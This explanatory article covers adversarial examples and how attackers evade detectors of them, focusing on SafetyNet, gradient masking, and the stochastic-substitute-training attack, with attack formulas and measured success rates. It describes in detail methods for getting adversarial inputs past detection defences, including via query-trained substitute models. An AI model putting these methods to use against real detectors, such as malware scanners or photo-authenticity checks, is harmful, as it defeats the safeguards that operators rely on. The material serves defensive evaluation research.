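# How attackers evade detectors of adversarial examples, and how evasion is measured

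## What a detector adds to a classifier, and what an attacker must now do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. With images, the change is often too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could make such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The weakness matters most where somebody gains from the wrong label. For example, a malware writer needs only a small edit that gets the program past a scanner and leaves it working.

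Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial inputs correctly, and most of those early attempts failed. By 2017 many had turned to detection, which looked easier. They left the classifier unchanged and added a detector, a second test meant to accept natural inputs and reject adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe this shift in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and evade all ten detectors they examine. Researchers have since kept developing new detectors and new ways to evade them.

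### How a small change alters a label

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a network that sorts pictures into ImageNet's categories. They moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture. Because the network was more confident in the wrong answer, an operator cannot weed out such inputs just by discarding low-confidence predictions.

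Random noise causes fewer errors than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. When they added random noise so heavy that a person can hardly read the digits, the classifier still classified about half of the images correctly. It misclassified all of their adversarial versions, although the typical change per pixel was roughly one-sixteenth as large.

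Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The logits for an input x are written Z(x), with Z(x)ᵢ for class i. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

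Goodfellow and colleagues trace the weakness to the weighted sums. Suppose an attacker raises every input number that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every one that has a negative weight by the same amount. All of these changes increase the sum, so with n inputs and weights of average size m, it rises by ε × m × n. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, the sum rises by about 96m, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range.

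Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. A norm turns a list of differences into one length. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single difference. If an attacker changes one grey pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the L0 size is 2, the L2 size is 0.5 and the L∞ size is 0.4.

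The L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Moving all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Moving a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms, which is smaller in L2 but about thirty times larger in L∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three norms perfectly measures what people notice. Readers therefore need to know the norm and scale of a limit on the attacker to interpret it. Some papers write 8/255 as 8, counting pixel values from 0 to 255. The limit, ε, is called the perturbation budget. Distortion is the size of the change an attack actually made, usually measured in L2.

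### Two standard attacks

The panda attack took a single step. It used the gradient, which tells the attacker for each pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for repeating the step many times, a method called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

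xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. Π is projection, which brings the image back inside the budget after each step. For an L∞ budget, it takes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε and moves it back to the limit. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes a fixed number of steps. This attack is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, and so steps in the direction that lowers the loss for t.

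Gradient steps can in principle get stuck at a poor solution. To check whether this happens with PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The number of steps does matter, though. Against a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack, with a budget of 8 out of 255, the one-step method left accuracy at 56.1%, while twenty steps of PGD cut it to 45.8%. Testing with only the weaker attack therefore makes the network look about ten points more robust.

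PGD fixes the budget and maximises the error. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 goes at the problem from the other end and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The first term is the squared distortion. The second compares the target's logit with the largest of the others. If the logits are 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for frog, and the attacker wants "dog", the difference is 9 − 4 = 5, and gradient descent reduces it. The constant κ (kappa) sets how far this second term can fall. With κ = 0, the term stops falling as soon as dog draws level with cat, so the image only just gets the wrong label, with the lowest distortion. With κ = 20, the term keeps falling until dog leads by 20, which requires more distortion but makes dog several hundred million times as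 probable as the runner-up under softmax.

The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search. Their loss uses logits instead of probabilities because the softmax output is almost flat near a confidently classified image. For one common loss built on probabilities, they measured an average gradient about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c works at both points. With logits, the attack succeeded on every test image, at a mean L2 distortion of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10 for randomly chosen targets. Its results are therefore usually reported as a distortion, whereas PGD's are reported as a success rate at a stated budget.

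Both methods need the network's gradients, which an outsider seldom has. An outsider can instead build adversarial examples on another model and rely on transferability: examples that fool one model often fool another, even one with a different design or different training data. Szegedy and colleagues found that, among six simple MNIST models, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one model also fooled another, depending on the pair. Raising κ increases the transfer rate. When Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, the rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%.

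### The second condition

Without a detector, the attacker only needs the classifier f to give the altered image x′ a wrong label t, while keeping x′ within a budget ε of the original. A detector gives each input a score g, higher for more suspicious inputs, and rejects any input that scores above φ. The attacker must then satisfy both f(x′) = t and g(x′) ≤ φ within the same budget.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this is harder than it sounds. PGD works neatly on a bare classifier because only one of the two requirements is awkward. The size limit is simple enough to enforce by projection, which leaves the label as the thing to optimise. A detector's score is usually as complicated a function of the pixels as the classifier's output, and projection cannot enforce it. The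 traditional answer is to add the two goals into one weighted joint loss:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + λ · g(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the detector counts in the attacker's search. With λ near zero, the attacker tends to get images that fool the classifier but that the detector rejects. If λ is very large, the detector accepts the images but the classifier still labels them correctly, so the attacker has gained nothing over the untouched photograph. A useful value lies between these extremes, though there may be no single value that works for the whole search.

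An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) identifies the loss function as the key component of any such attack. Two attackers with the same access and budget can get very different results if one picks a loss that is hard to optimise with gradient descent.

### What the attacker knows

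*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) distinguished attackers who know the trained classifier from attackers who must approximate it. Carlini and Wagner adapted this scheme to detectors in 2017, with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute of the same type on other data, runs a perfect-knowledge attack on it, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the real system. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and can compute gradients through both. If the attacker can query the real system, Biggio and colleagues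 recommend training the substitute on its outputs.

The levels also give an order of testing. The zero-knowledge attack comes first, because a detector that misses those examples has already failed. The perfect-knowledge attack comes next, because if it fails, a limited-knowledge attack will fail too. The limited-knowledge attack is worth running only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. Real attackers rarely have perfect knowledge, but *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a case study of Android malware detection, defends the assumption because it gives an upper bound on the damage. That holds only when the attack is a good one.

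### Thresholds and rates

The detector rejects any input whose score reaches a threshold φ, which the operator chooses. The false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that the detector rejects. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. Lowering φ raises both rates. A detector that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%, but it is useless because its false positive rate is also 100%.

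Operators can set the threshold from clean inputs alone. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) score held-out clean images and set a separate threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of the scores. They aim for a false positive rate near 5%, and measured 5.55% on CIFAR-10's test images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, uses a target of 2%. A service that receives 10,000 clean images a day would wrongly refuse 500 of them at a 5% rate and 200 at 2%.

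A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random natural input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate adversarial examples as more natural than natural inputs. Because the AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, it can be fairly high even when the detector catches few adversarial examples at a tolerable false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole curve.

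None of these figures includes whether the attack fooled the classifier in the first place. Suppose an attacker alters ten images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, with this outcome:

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier gives the wrong label | 6 | 2 |
| Classifier still gives the right label | 1 | 1 |

The joint success rate is the share of all attacked inputs that are both misclassified and accepted, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The bypass rate counts only the images that fooled the classifier, so it is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The detection rate on those eight is the remaining 25%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use such a bypass rate, measured over 1,000 targeted examples that had already fooled the classifier. The gap between the two rates widens when the classifier is hard to fool. If only two of the ten images had fooled it and the detector had accepted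 both, the bypass rate would be 100% and the joint success rate 20%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. If the operator in the first case lowers φ until the detector rejects four more of the six successful images, the joint success rate drops to 20% and the bypass rate to 25%, but false positives increase. Bryniarski and colleagues use SR@N, the joint success rate of targeted attacks when the threshold is set to give a false positive rate of N percent. An SR@5 of 94% can mean that 94% of the images took the target label and the detector rejected none, or that all of them took it and the detector rejected 6%. They report SR@5, a setting common in earlier work, and SR@50, at which the detector would reject half of all natural images.

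## SafetyNet: rejecting inputs by their pattern of internal activations

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) describes a detector that inspects how a classifier responds to an image, rather than the image itself. Lu and colleagues attached the detector to a late layer of an ordinary image classifier and designed it so that an attacker would have almost no gradient to follow. In their tests, most attempts to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time failed.

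SafetyNet is based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples produce different patterns of ReLU activation in the late layers of a network than natural images do. The final layer has only learned to label familiar patterns, so its output for an unfamiliar one is unreliable. If this is right, a detector can reject unfamiliar patterns even when they come from attacks it wasn't trained on. The hypothesis would also explain transferability, since an image that causes odd patterns in one network would tend to cause them in others.

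### Turning activations into a code

SafetyNet runs the image through the classifier as usual and reads the output of every ReLU in one late layer. The classifier was a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and VGG19 for ImageNet. In VGG19, the detector read the 4,096 ReLUs of fc7, the layer just before the one that outputs the logits.

SafetyNet then quantises the outputs, replacing each with one of a few levels. One threshold gives a binary code, and three thresholds give a four-level code. Suppose four ReLUs output 0, 2.3, 0.4 and 5.1. With one threshold at 0.5, the code is 0, 1, 0, 1. With thresholds at 0.5, 2 and 4, it is 0, 2, 0, 3. Raising the second output from 2.3 to 2.4 changes neither code. Lu and colleagues believe this coarse summary keeps subtle but irrelevant differences from affecting the detector.

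Finally, a support vector machine (SVM) compares the code with codes stored from training. An SVM is a classifier that bases its decision on a selection of its training examples. This one uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that fades with distance. Its score for a code c is

g(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp( −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + b

Here cᵢ is a stored code, and yᵢ is +1 if that code came from an adversarial example and −1 if it came from a natural image. Training sets the weight αᵢ and the offset b. The exponential is the kernel, which equals 1 when the two codes are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ (sigma) sets how quickly. The detector therefore tends to give a new code the label of the stored codes closest to it.

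### Why the attacker finds no gradient

For binary codes, the squared distance ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the number of ReLUs on which the codes disagree. If a code differs from a stored natural code on 20 ReLUs, less than half a percent of fc7, the kernel is exp(−10) ≈ 0.00005 with σ = 1 and exp(−20/18) ≈ 0.33 with σ = 3.

An attacker who wants to imitate that natural code needs to know whether each small step helps. Correcting one of the 20 mismatches raises the kernel by about 0.019 when σ is 3, but by only 0.00003 when σ is 1. With a small σ, the attacker therefore sees almost no change in the score until the code is nearly acceptable. Far from every stored code, the score stays close to b whichever way the attacker moves. Lu and colleagues rely on this effect, though they do not give their value of σ.

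Quantisation also blocks the gradient. To find out how a pixel affects the score, the attacker multiplies the effects of the pixel on the ReLUs, of the ReLUs on the code, and of the code on the score. The second effect is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in a ReLU's output usually doesn't change the code. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in language models whose numbers have been heavily rounded to save memory. These models look resistant to simple gradient attacks, but attackers evade them by building adversarial examples on a smooth, full-precision copy.

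This is gradient masking, in which the defence deprives gradient-based attacks of a useful direction but does not remove the adversarial examples. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), it is one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later fails. It can arise by accident, as in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, which traces zero gradients to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In SafetyNet the masking is deliberate, and Lu and colleagues call it "gradient obfuscation". They acknowledge that hiding the gradient does not protect ordinary networks, because an attacker can use the gradient of a similar network instead, but they argue that SafetyNet is an exception.

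A narrow kernel can also give real protection, so the failure of a gradient attack is ambiguous. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017) examined SVMs with this kind of kernel, used directly as classifiers. Narrowing the kernel past a certain width abruptly made gradient-descent attacks much less successful, without reducing accuracy. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, also measured higher robustness with narrower kernels. They then repeated their attacks with a gradient-free method, which estimates the attack direction from the model's outputs alone. They found no sign of gradient masking in most of their models. For one family, however, the gradient-free attack lowered accuracy well below the level the gradient attacks had reached, so the apparent robustness was partly false. SafetyNet's evaluation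 doesn't include a gradient-free attack of this kind.

### Type I and Type II attacks

Lu and colleagues distinguish two types of attack. A Type I attack produces an image close to a natural one that the classifier mislabels. A Type II attack must also get the detector to accept the image. A Type I attacker ignores the detector, as a zero-knowledge attacker does. A Type II attacker may have full access to SafetyNet or may have to craft the image using other networks.

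*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), published earlier the same year, introduced a detector that did about as well as SafetyNet against Type I attacks. The detector is a small neural network that branches off the classifier at an intermediate layer and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. Metzen and colleagues trained it on ordinary images and adversarial versions of them, leaving the classifier unchanged. It receives unquantised activations, so gradients pass through it easily. When Lu and colleagues trained both detectors on one attack and tested them on others, SafetyNet kept more of its accuracy, which supports their claim that quantised patterns generalise better.

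To run Type II attacks with full access, the researchers first had to give SafetyNet a gradient that the attacks could follow. They replaced each hard threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and increased σ to widen the kernel. The attacks therefore targeted a modified version of SafetyNet, not the original detector.

A steeper sigmoid can copy the code more accurately but leave the attacker with a smaller slope to follow. Suppose that a ReLU's output lies 0.1 above its threshold, so that the true code is 1. A sigmoid with a steepness λ of 10 gives 0.73 and a slope of about 2. This slope is large enough to guide the attacker's search, but 0.73 is a poor approximation of the true code. With λ = 100, the sigmoid gives 0.99995, but the slope drops to about 0.005. Lu and colleagues suggest that their attacks tended to fail because it is hard to find a steepness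 that balances accuracy with ease of search.

A later method, presented by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, largely avoids the compromise. It computes the defence's output with the real, unsmoothed function and uses a smooth approximation only for the gradient. The attacker then always knows the true result of a step, even though the direction is approximate. In their experience, smoothing both calculations was either completely ineffective or many times less effective. The SafetyNet paper describes the weaker version, in which the objective itself is smoothed.

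Their results on another defence, thermometer encoding, suggest how much this can matter. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros by comparing it with a series of thresholds, much as SafetyNet does with activations. Its creators' attack left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1% with half that budget, which shows that the first attack had missed many vulnerable images.

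### Joint success rates, and a test of the classifier's confidence

SafetyNet also divides the probability of the second most likely class by that of the most likely class, and rejects the image if the ratio exceeds a limit. An image with 60% for dog and 15% for cat has a ratio of 0.25. Lu and colleagues set the limit at 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.5 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The rule rejects 7.2% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and 11.0% on ImageNet, so it adds noticeably to the false positive rate.

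They tested SafetyNet, with its four-level codes, and Metzen's subnetwork against Type II versions of several standard attacks. The L0 and L2 attacks look for a change that is small in the L0 or L2 norm. The one-step attack is the method from the panda example. DeepFool estimates where the nearest class boundary is and moves the image just across it. The tables give joint success rates in percent.

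CIFAR-10:

| Type II attack | SafetyNet | SafetyNet with ratio rule | Subnetwork | Subnetwork with ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 19.73 | 9.86 | 20.73 | 19.69 |
| L2 | 18.70 | 7.32 | 12.30 | 11.57 |
| One-step | 6.86 | 3.41 | 1.89 | 1.19 |
| DeepFool | 22.01 | 8.32 | 96.24 | 35.39 |

ImageNet:

| Type II attack | SafetyNet | SafetyNet with ratio rule | Subnetwork | Subnetwork with ratio rule |
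|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 25.15 | 23.19 | 70.52 | 52.56 |
| L2 | 26.40 | 15.05 | 36.43 | 26.66 |
| One-step | 12.97 | 8.26 | 21.25 | 12.16 |
| DeepFool | 45.26 | 2.32 | 100.00 | 4.49 |
| DeepFool, true label forced out of the top five | 30.08 | 15.52 | 42.24 | 21.99 |

On ImageNet, attacks succeeded less often against SafetyNet than against the subnetwork in every comparison. The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Without the ratio rule, the L2 and one-step attacks succeeded more often against SafetyNet, and the L0 results are nearly equal. SafetyNet's large advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from DeepFool, which got past the subnetwork on 96% of images.

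The comparison also uses a fairly weak baseline. Metzen and colleagues had fooled their own detector with Type II attacks and then trained a more robust one, although the SafetyNet paper's supplement states that they had not investigated such attacks. Lu and colleagues appear to have tested against the original detector.

Low rates in these tables are only partly due to the detector, because some of the attacks often failed to change the classifier's label at all. The tables also don't list perturbation budgets. L2 attacks usually have no size limit, and an attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into one that the system accepts with a different label. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat a success rate below 100% for an unbounded attack as evidence that the search got stuck. If the L2 attack here was unbounded, its 18.70% rate reflects the limits of the search more than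 the robustness of SafetyNet.

The ratio rule looks most effective against DeepFool on ImageNet, where it cuts DeepFool's success rate from 45% to 2% against SafetyNet and from 100% to 4% against the subnetwork. The rule works so well here because DeepFool stops just past a class boundary, where the top two classes are nearly tied.

However, the attackers were not trying to pass the rule. The share of misclassified images is the same with and without it, which indicates that Lu and colleagues applied it afterwards to the same adversarial examples. An adaptive attacker would aim for higher confidence from the start. A ratio of 0.25 means that the winning class's logit leads by ln 4, or about 1.4, and a ratio of 0.5 means a lead of about 0.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack can produce the larger lead with κ set to 1.4, much less than the 20 they used for transfer. The rule is a serious obstacle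 only if the extra confidence makes an image easier for the SVM to detect.

### Are confident wrong labels easier to detect?

Lu and colleagues observe that adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong label tend to have more abnormal activation patterns. DeepFool's examples are sometimes hard to detect, but the classifier gives their wrong labels low confidence. If the attacker raises the confidence, the detector catches them much more easily. SafetyNet would then stop the attacker at either level of confidence, because the ratio rule rejects low-confidence labels and the SVM rejects confident wrong ones.

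Some of the measurements are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave its top class an average probability of 95% on natural images, but only 69% to 75% on images from Type II attacks against SafetyNet. On images from the L0 and L2 attacks against the subnetwork, the average was about 96%. Attacks that fool the SVM therefore seem to leave the classifier less confident than attacks that fool the subnetwork.

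The L0 attack on ImageNet was an exception. The classifier gave its images an average top probability of 77%, close to the 82% for natural images, so nearly all those that got past the SVM also passed the ratio rule. The rule lowered the attack's success only from 25.15% to 23.19%.

With other detectors, high-confidence adversarial examples can instead be harder to detect. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018; Pei-Hsuan Lu, not SafetyNet's Jiajun Lu) tested a detector that measures how an input's hidden activations are spaced relative to those of its nearest neighbours. They raised κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack and retrained the detector each time on examples of the same confidence, which should have favoured the defender. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 65% at κ = 10 and 43% at κ = 20. Athalye and colleagues found that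 this type of detector accepted 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples and 98% of unmodified images, so it hardly distinguished between them. The attacker did not take the detector into account in either experiment.

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) tested a detector closer to SafetyNet in design, which also used RBF-kernel SVMs on a network's internal activations but didn't quantise them. The attacker knew about the detector and tried to make a wrong class win by as much as possible within a limit on how much each image could change. When the limit was small, the altered images landed far from the training examples of every class, and the detector rejected more of them as the limit increased. At larger limits, the detector rejected fewer images because they came to resemble the class they imitated and it could no longer tell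 them apart from real examples of that class.

This result suggests why both observations can be true. An image perturbed just enough to leave its own class may have unusual activations, and perturbing it slightly more may make them more unusual. A much larger perturbation can make them resemble those of natural examples of the wrong class. That is a problem for SafetyNet's founding hypothesis, which requires adversarial patterns to stay different from natural ones. Sotgiu and colleagues note that in the last layer, adversarial examples become indistinguishable from the target class even with small perturbations, so they combine several layers. None of these experiments tested SafetyNet itself, but they show that its observation about confidence does not always hold.

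### SceneProof

Lu and colleagues also built SceneProof, an application meant to prove that a photograph shows a real scene. The camera records a depth map along with the colours, and a classifier checks whether the two are consistent. They took real pairs from recordings of living rooms and bedrooms, and made fakes in ways such as swapping depth maps between pictures or estimating depth from the colours. Attackers could change only the depth map.

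The most important error is accepting a fake as real. Without an attack, the plain classifier accepted 16.3% of fakes, and SafetyNet with a detector on fc7 accepted 9.7%. Under a gradient attack with full access, the rate rose to 32.8% for the plain classifier and 16.3% for SafetyNet, while the rate for Metzen's subnetwork rose from 8.4% to 26.3%. A version of SafetyNet with detectors on three layers accepted 13.2% of fakes under attack. However, SafetyNet also rejected 9% to 10% of genuine, correctly labelled pairs.

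The opposite error, in which the system labels a real scene as fake and the detector raises no alarm, is a useful check on the attack. Against the plain classifier, the gradient attack, which had full access to the model, succeeded on 55.3% of real scenes, compared with 40.3% for the best transfer attack, which was built on a separate ResNet. Against SafetyNet with one detector, the transfer attack did better, succeeding on 27.2% of real scenes compared with 3.7% for the Type II gradient attack.

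An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, including building examples on another network. Such an attacker's true success rate is therefore at least 27.2%, and the 3.7% rate is low only because the gradient search failed. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks beating white-box ones as one sign of masked gradients. This pattern appears in SafetyNet's own results, but Lu and colleagues read them as evidence of robustness.

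### The argument that the search is hard in principle

The paper's final argument is theoretical. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into cells, and within each cell its outputs change linearly. There are far more cells than training images, so most cells contain none, and training does little to constrain the outputs there. Lu and colleagues argue that adversarial examples lie in these empty cells. An image must cross many cell boundaries to reach one, and each crossing switches some ReLU on or off, which would account for the odd activation patterns.

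The SafetyNet paper then considers an attacker who picks a code that the SVM accepts and searches for a nearby image that produces it. The paper shows that the set of inputs giving even one element of the code its required value can be disconnected. A disconnected set is not convex, because a straight line between two of its points can leave it. The paper concludes from this that the attacker's optimisation problem is intractable.

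For example, a unit's output, as a function of one input number x, might consist of two triangular bumps of height 1, centred at 0 and 1 and each extending 0.4 to either side. With a threshold of 0.5, the code is 1 when x is within 0.2 of either centre and 0 otherwise, so the acceptable values form two separate intervals. An attacker starting at x = 0.3 is already on the slope of the first bump and only has to move 0.1 to the left, but at x = 0.5 the output is flat and doesn't show which way to move.

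The set is disconnected in both cases, yet the second attacker succeeds at once. Without convexity, following the slope is not guaranteed to lead to the best solution, but a search may still succeed. The attacker does not need the best solution, only an image within the budget that is misclassified and accepted. The SVM accepts a range of codes, so the attacker does not have to reproduce a particular one.

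Yadav and colleagues point out that finding an adversarial example for a plain classifier is also generally a non-convex problem, unless the model is linear in its input, and that attackers still solve it approximately by local search. SafetyNet's creators similarly expect standard gradient methods to find some of the empty regions where a plain network's adversarial examples lie. Their construction shows that a ReLU network can contain awkward bumps, but not that trained networks contain enough of them near natural images to stop an attacker.

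Lu and colleagues are more cautious in their closing discussion, where they wish for a better architecture that would force the attacker to solve a hard discrete problem that "does not naturally admit smoothing". SafetyNet can be smoothed. Their own smoothing worked poorly, but *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) later evaded the detector by training a smooth model to imitate it.

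## Bypassing SafetyNet with a substitute model

In 2018, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller evaded SafetyNet without computing any gradient through it. Their method, *Stochastic Substitute Training*, queries the system with noisy images, trains ordinary neural networks to reproduce its answers, and runs a gradient attack on those networks. It succeeded on 98% of the images against a replica of SafetyNet for handwritten digits.

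The attacker can submit any image and see the classifier's logits and the detector's score. The attacker knows a detector is present, but not its parameters, its training data or which layer it takes input from. For a similar situation, Biggio and colleagues recommend training a substitute on the target's outputs.

Few real services would reveal this much. A service usually returns a label, sometimes with probabilities, and has no reason to publish its detector's score. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks needing less access might be more practical, and recommend their own as a benchmark for defences that hide their gradients.

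### Imitating the system around each image

To attack the replica, they made seven copies of MNIST's 10,000 test images and added random noise to every pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise was at most 0.05 in the first copy, 0.10 in the second, and so on up to 0.35. They recorded the replica's outputs for all 70,000 images, then trained two networks to reproduce the logits and a third to reproduce the detector's score from the raw pixels.

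The networks that imitate the classifier minimise the squared error between their own logits and the recorded ones:

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ ( Z(xᵢ + rᵢ)ⱼ − Z′(xᵢ + rᵢ)ⱼ )²

Here Z and Z′ are the logits of the target and the substitute, rᵢ is the noise added to image xᵢ, N is the number of noisy images and K is the number of classes. If the target's logits are 9, 4 and 1 and the substitute's are 8, 5 and 1, the loss for that image is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, even though both models choose the same label. The substitute therefore has to learn how close each wrong class is to being chosen. Probabilities would be less useful, because a little noise may change them so little that rounding hides the difference.

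Quantisation makes SafetyNet's score flat almost everywhere, but an attacker can still use queries to measure how the score differs between points. Suppose a detector's output depends on one pixel and jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel passes 0.5. At 0.45 the gradient is zero, but if the attacker adds noise of up to 0.1, the samples spread between 0.35 and 0.55 and a quarter of them land beyond the jump. The straight line that best fits these samples has a slope of about 5.6, which the attacker can use to choose which way to move the pixel. With noise of up to 0.02, no sample reaches the jump and the fitted line is flat.

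Hashemi and colleagues expect a substitute trained on very noisy images to lead to larger changes than are needed to fool the target. The attacker doesn't know in advance how robust the target is, so the attacker mixes several noise levels.

### Searching on the substitutes, checking on the real system

The attacker now runs a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the substitutes, which have usable gradients:

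minimise c · ‖δ‖ + ℓ(x + δ)

The change to the image is δ, and ℓ is Carlini and Wagner's logit loss with its confidence margin κ. In this version c multiplies the distortion, so lowering c allows a larger change. (The proceedings version of *Stochastic Substitute Training* puts c in front of ℓ, but the algorithm makes sense only with c on the distortion.)

After every gradient step, the attacker submits the altered image to the real system. Against SafetyNet, a candidate must pass three checks:

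- The classifier gives it a wrong label.
- It passes SafetyNet's ratio rule, with the limit at 0.25.
- The SVM detector accepts it.

The attacker lowers c at each step, letting the image move further from the original, until a candidate passes. The attacker then stores that candidate and raises c to look for a smaller change that also passes. After 300 steps the attacker starts again from a new random change, with a larger κ to improve transfer. Three such runs take up to 900 queries per image, on top of the 70,000 used for training.

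Because of these checks, the attack can succeed even if the substitutes are wrong about many images. They only need to guide the search to one image that the real system mislabels and accepts.

Hashemi and colleagues train a substitute for the detector but don't explain how they include the substitute's score in the loss. A weighted joint loss would be the obvious choice.

### Results on the replica

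SafetyNet's code was not public, so Hashemi and colleagues built their own version on a small MNIST classifier with 99.15% accuracy. The detector took the outputs of the 2,048 ReLUs in the first fully connected layer and sorted each into one of four levels. Lu and colleagues had not explained how to choose the thresholds, so Hashemi's team used the quartiles of the positive outputs. They trained the detector's SVM on adversarial versions of 5,000 training images, and it reached 95.15% accuracy.

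The attack used the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and the detector accepted. It achieved a joint success rate of 98% with a mean L2 distortion of 3.37. Turning about 11 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white, or changing every pixel by 0.12, would cause the same distortion.

Lu and colleagues had expected the ratio rule and the SVM together to stop attacks at any level of confidence in the wrong label. On the replica, 98 of the 100 images had an adversarial version that evaded both.

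Two attacks with less access did much worse on the same replica. One used only the predicted labels to train a substitute, then took a single gradient step. The other attacked four separately trained MNIST networks at once, making no queries while building its examples. Its success depended on how heavily it penalised distortion.

| Attack on the replica | Joint success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
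|---|---|---|
| Stochastic substitute training | 98% | 3.37 |
| Substitute trained on labels, one-step attack | 0% | – |
| Four separate networks, heaviest penalty | 0% | – |
| Four separate networks, penalty 10 times lighter | 2% | 3.83 |
| Four separate networks, penalty 100 times lighter | 17% | 5.58 |
| Four separate networks, penalty 1,000 times lighter | 17% | 6.26 |

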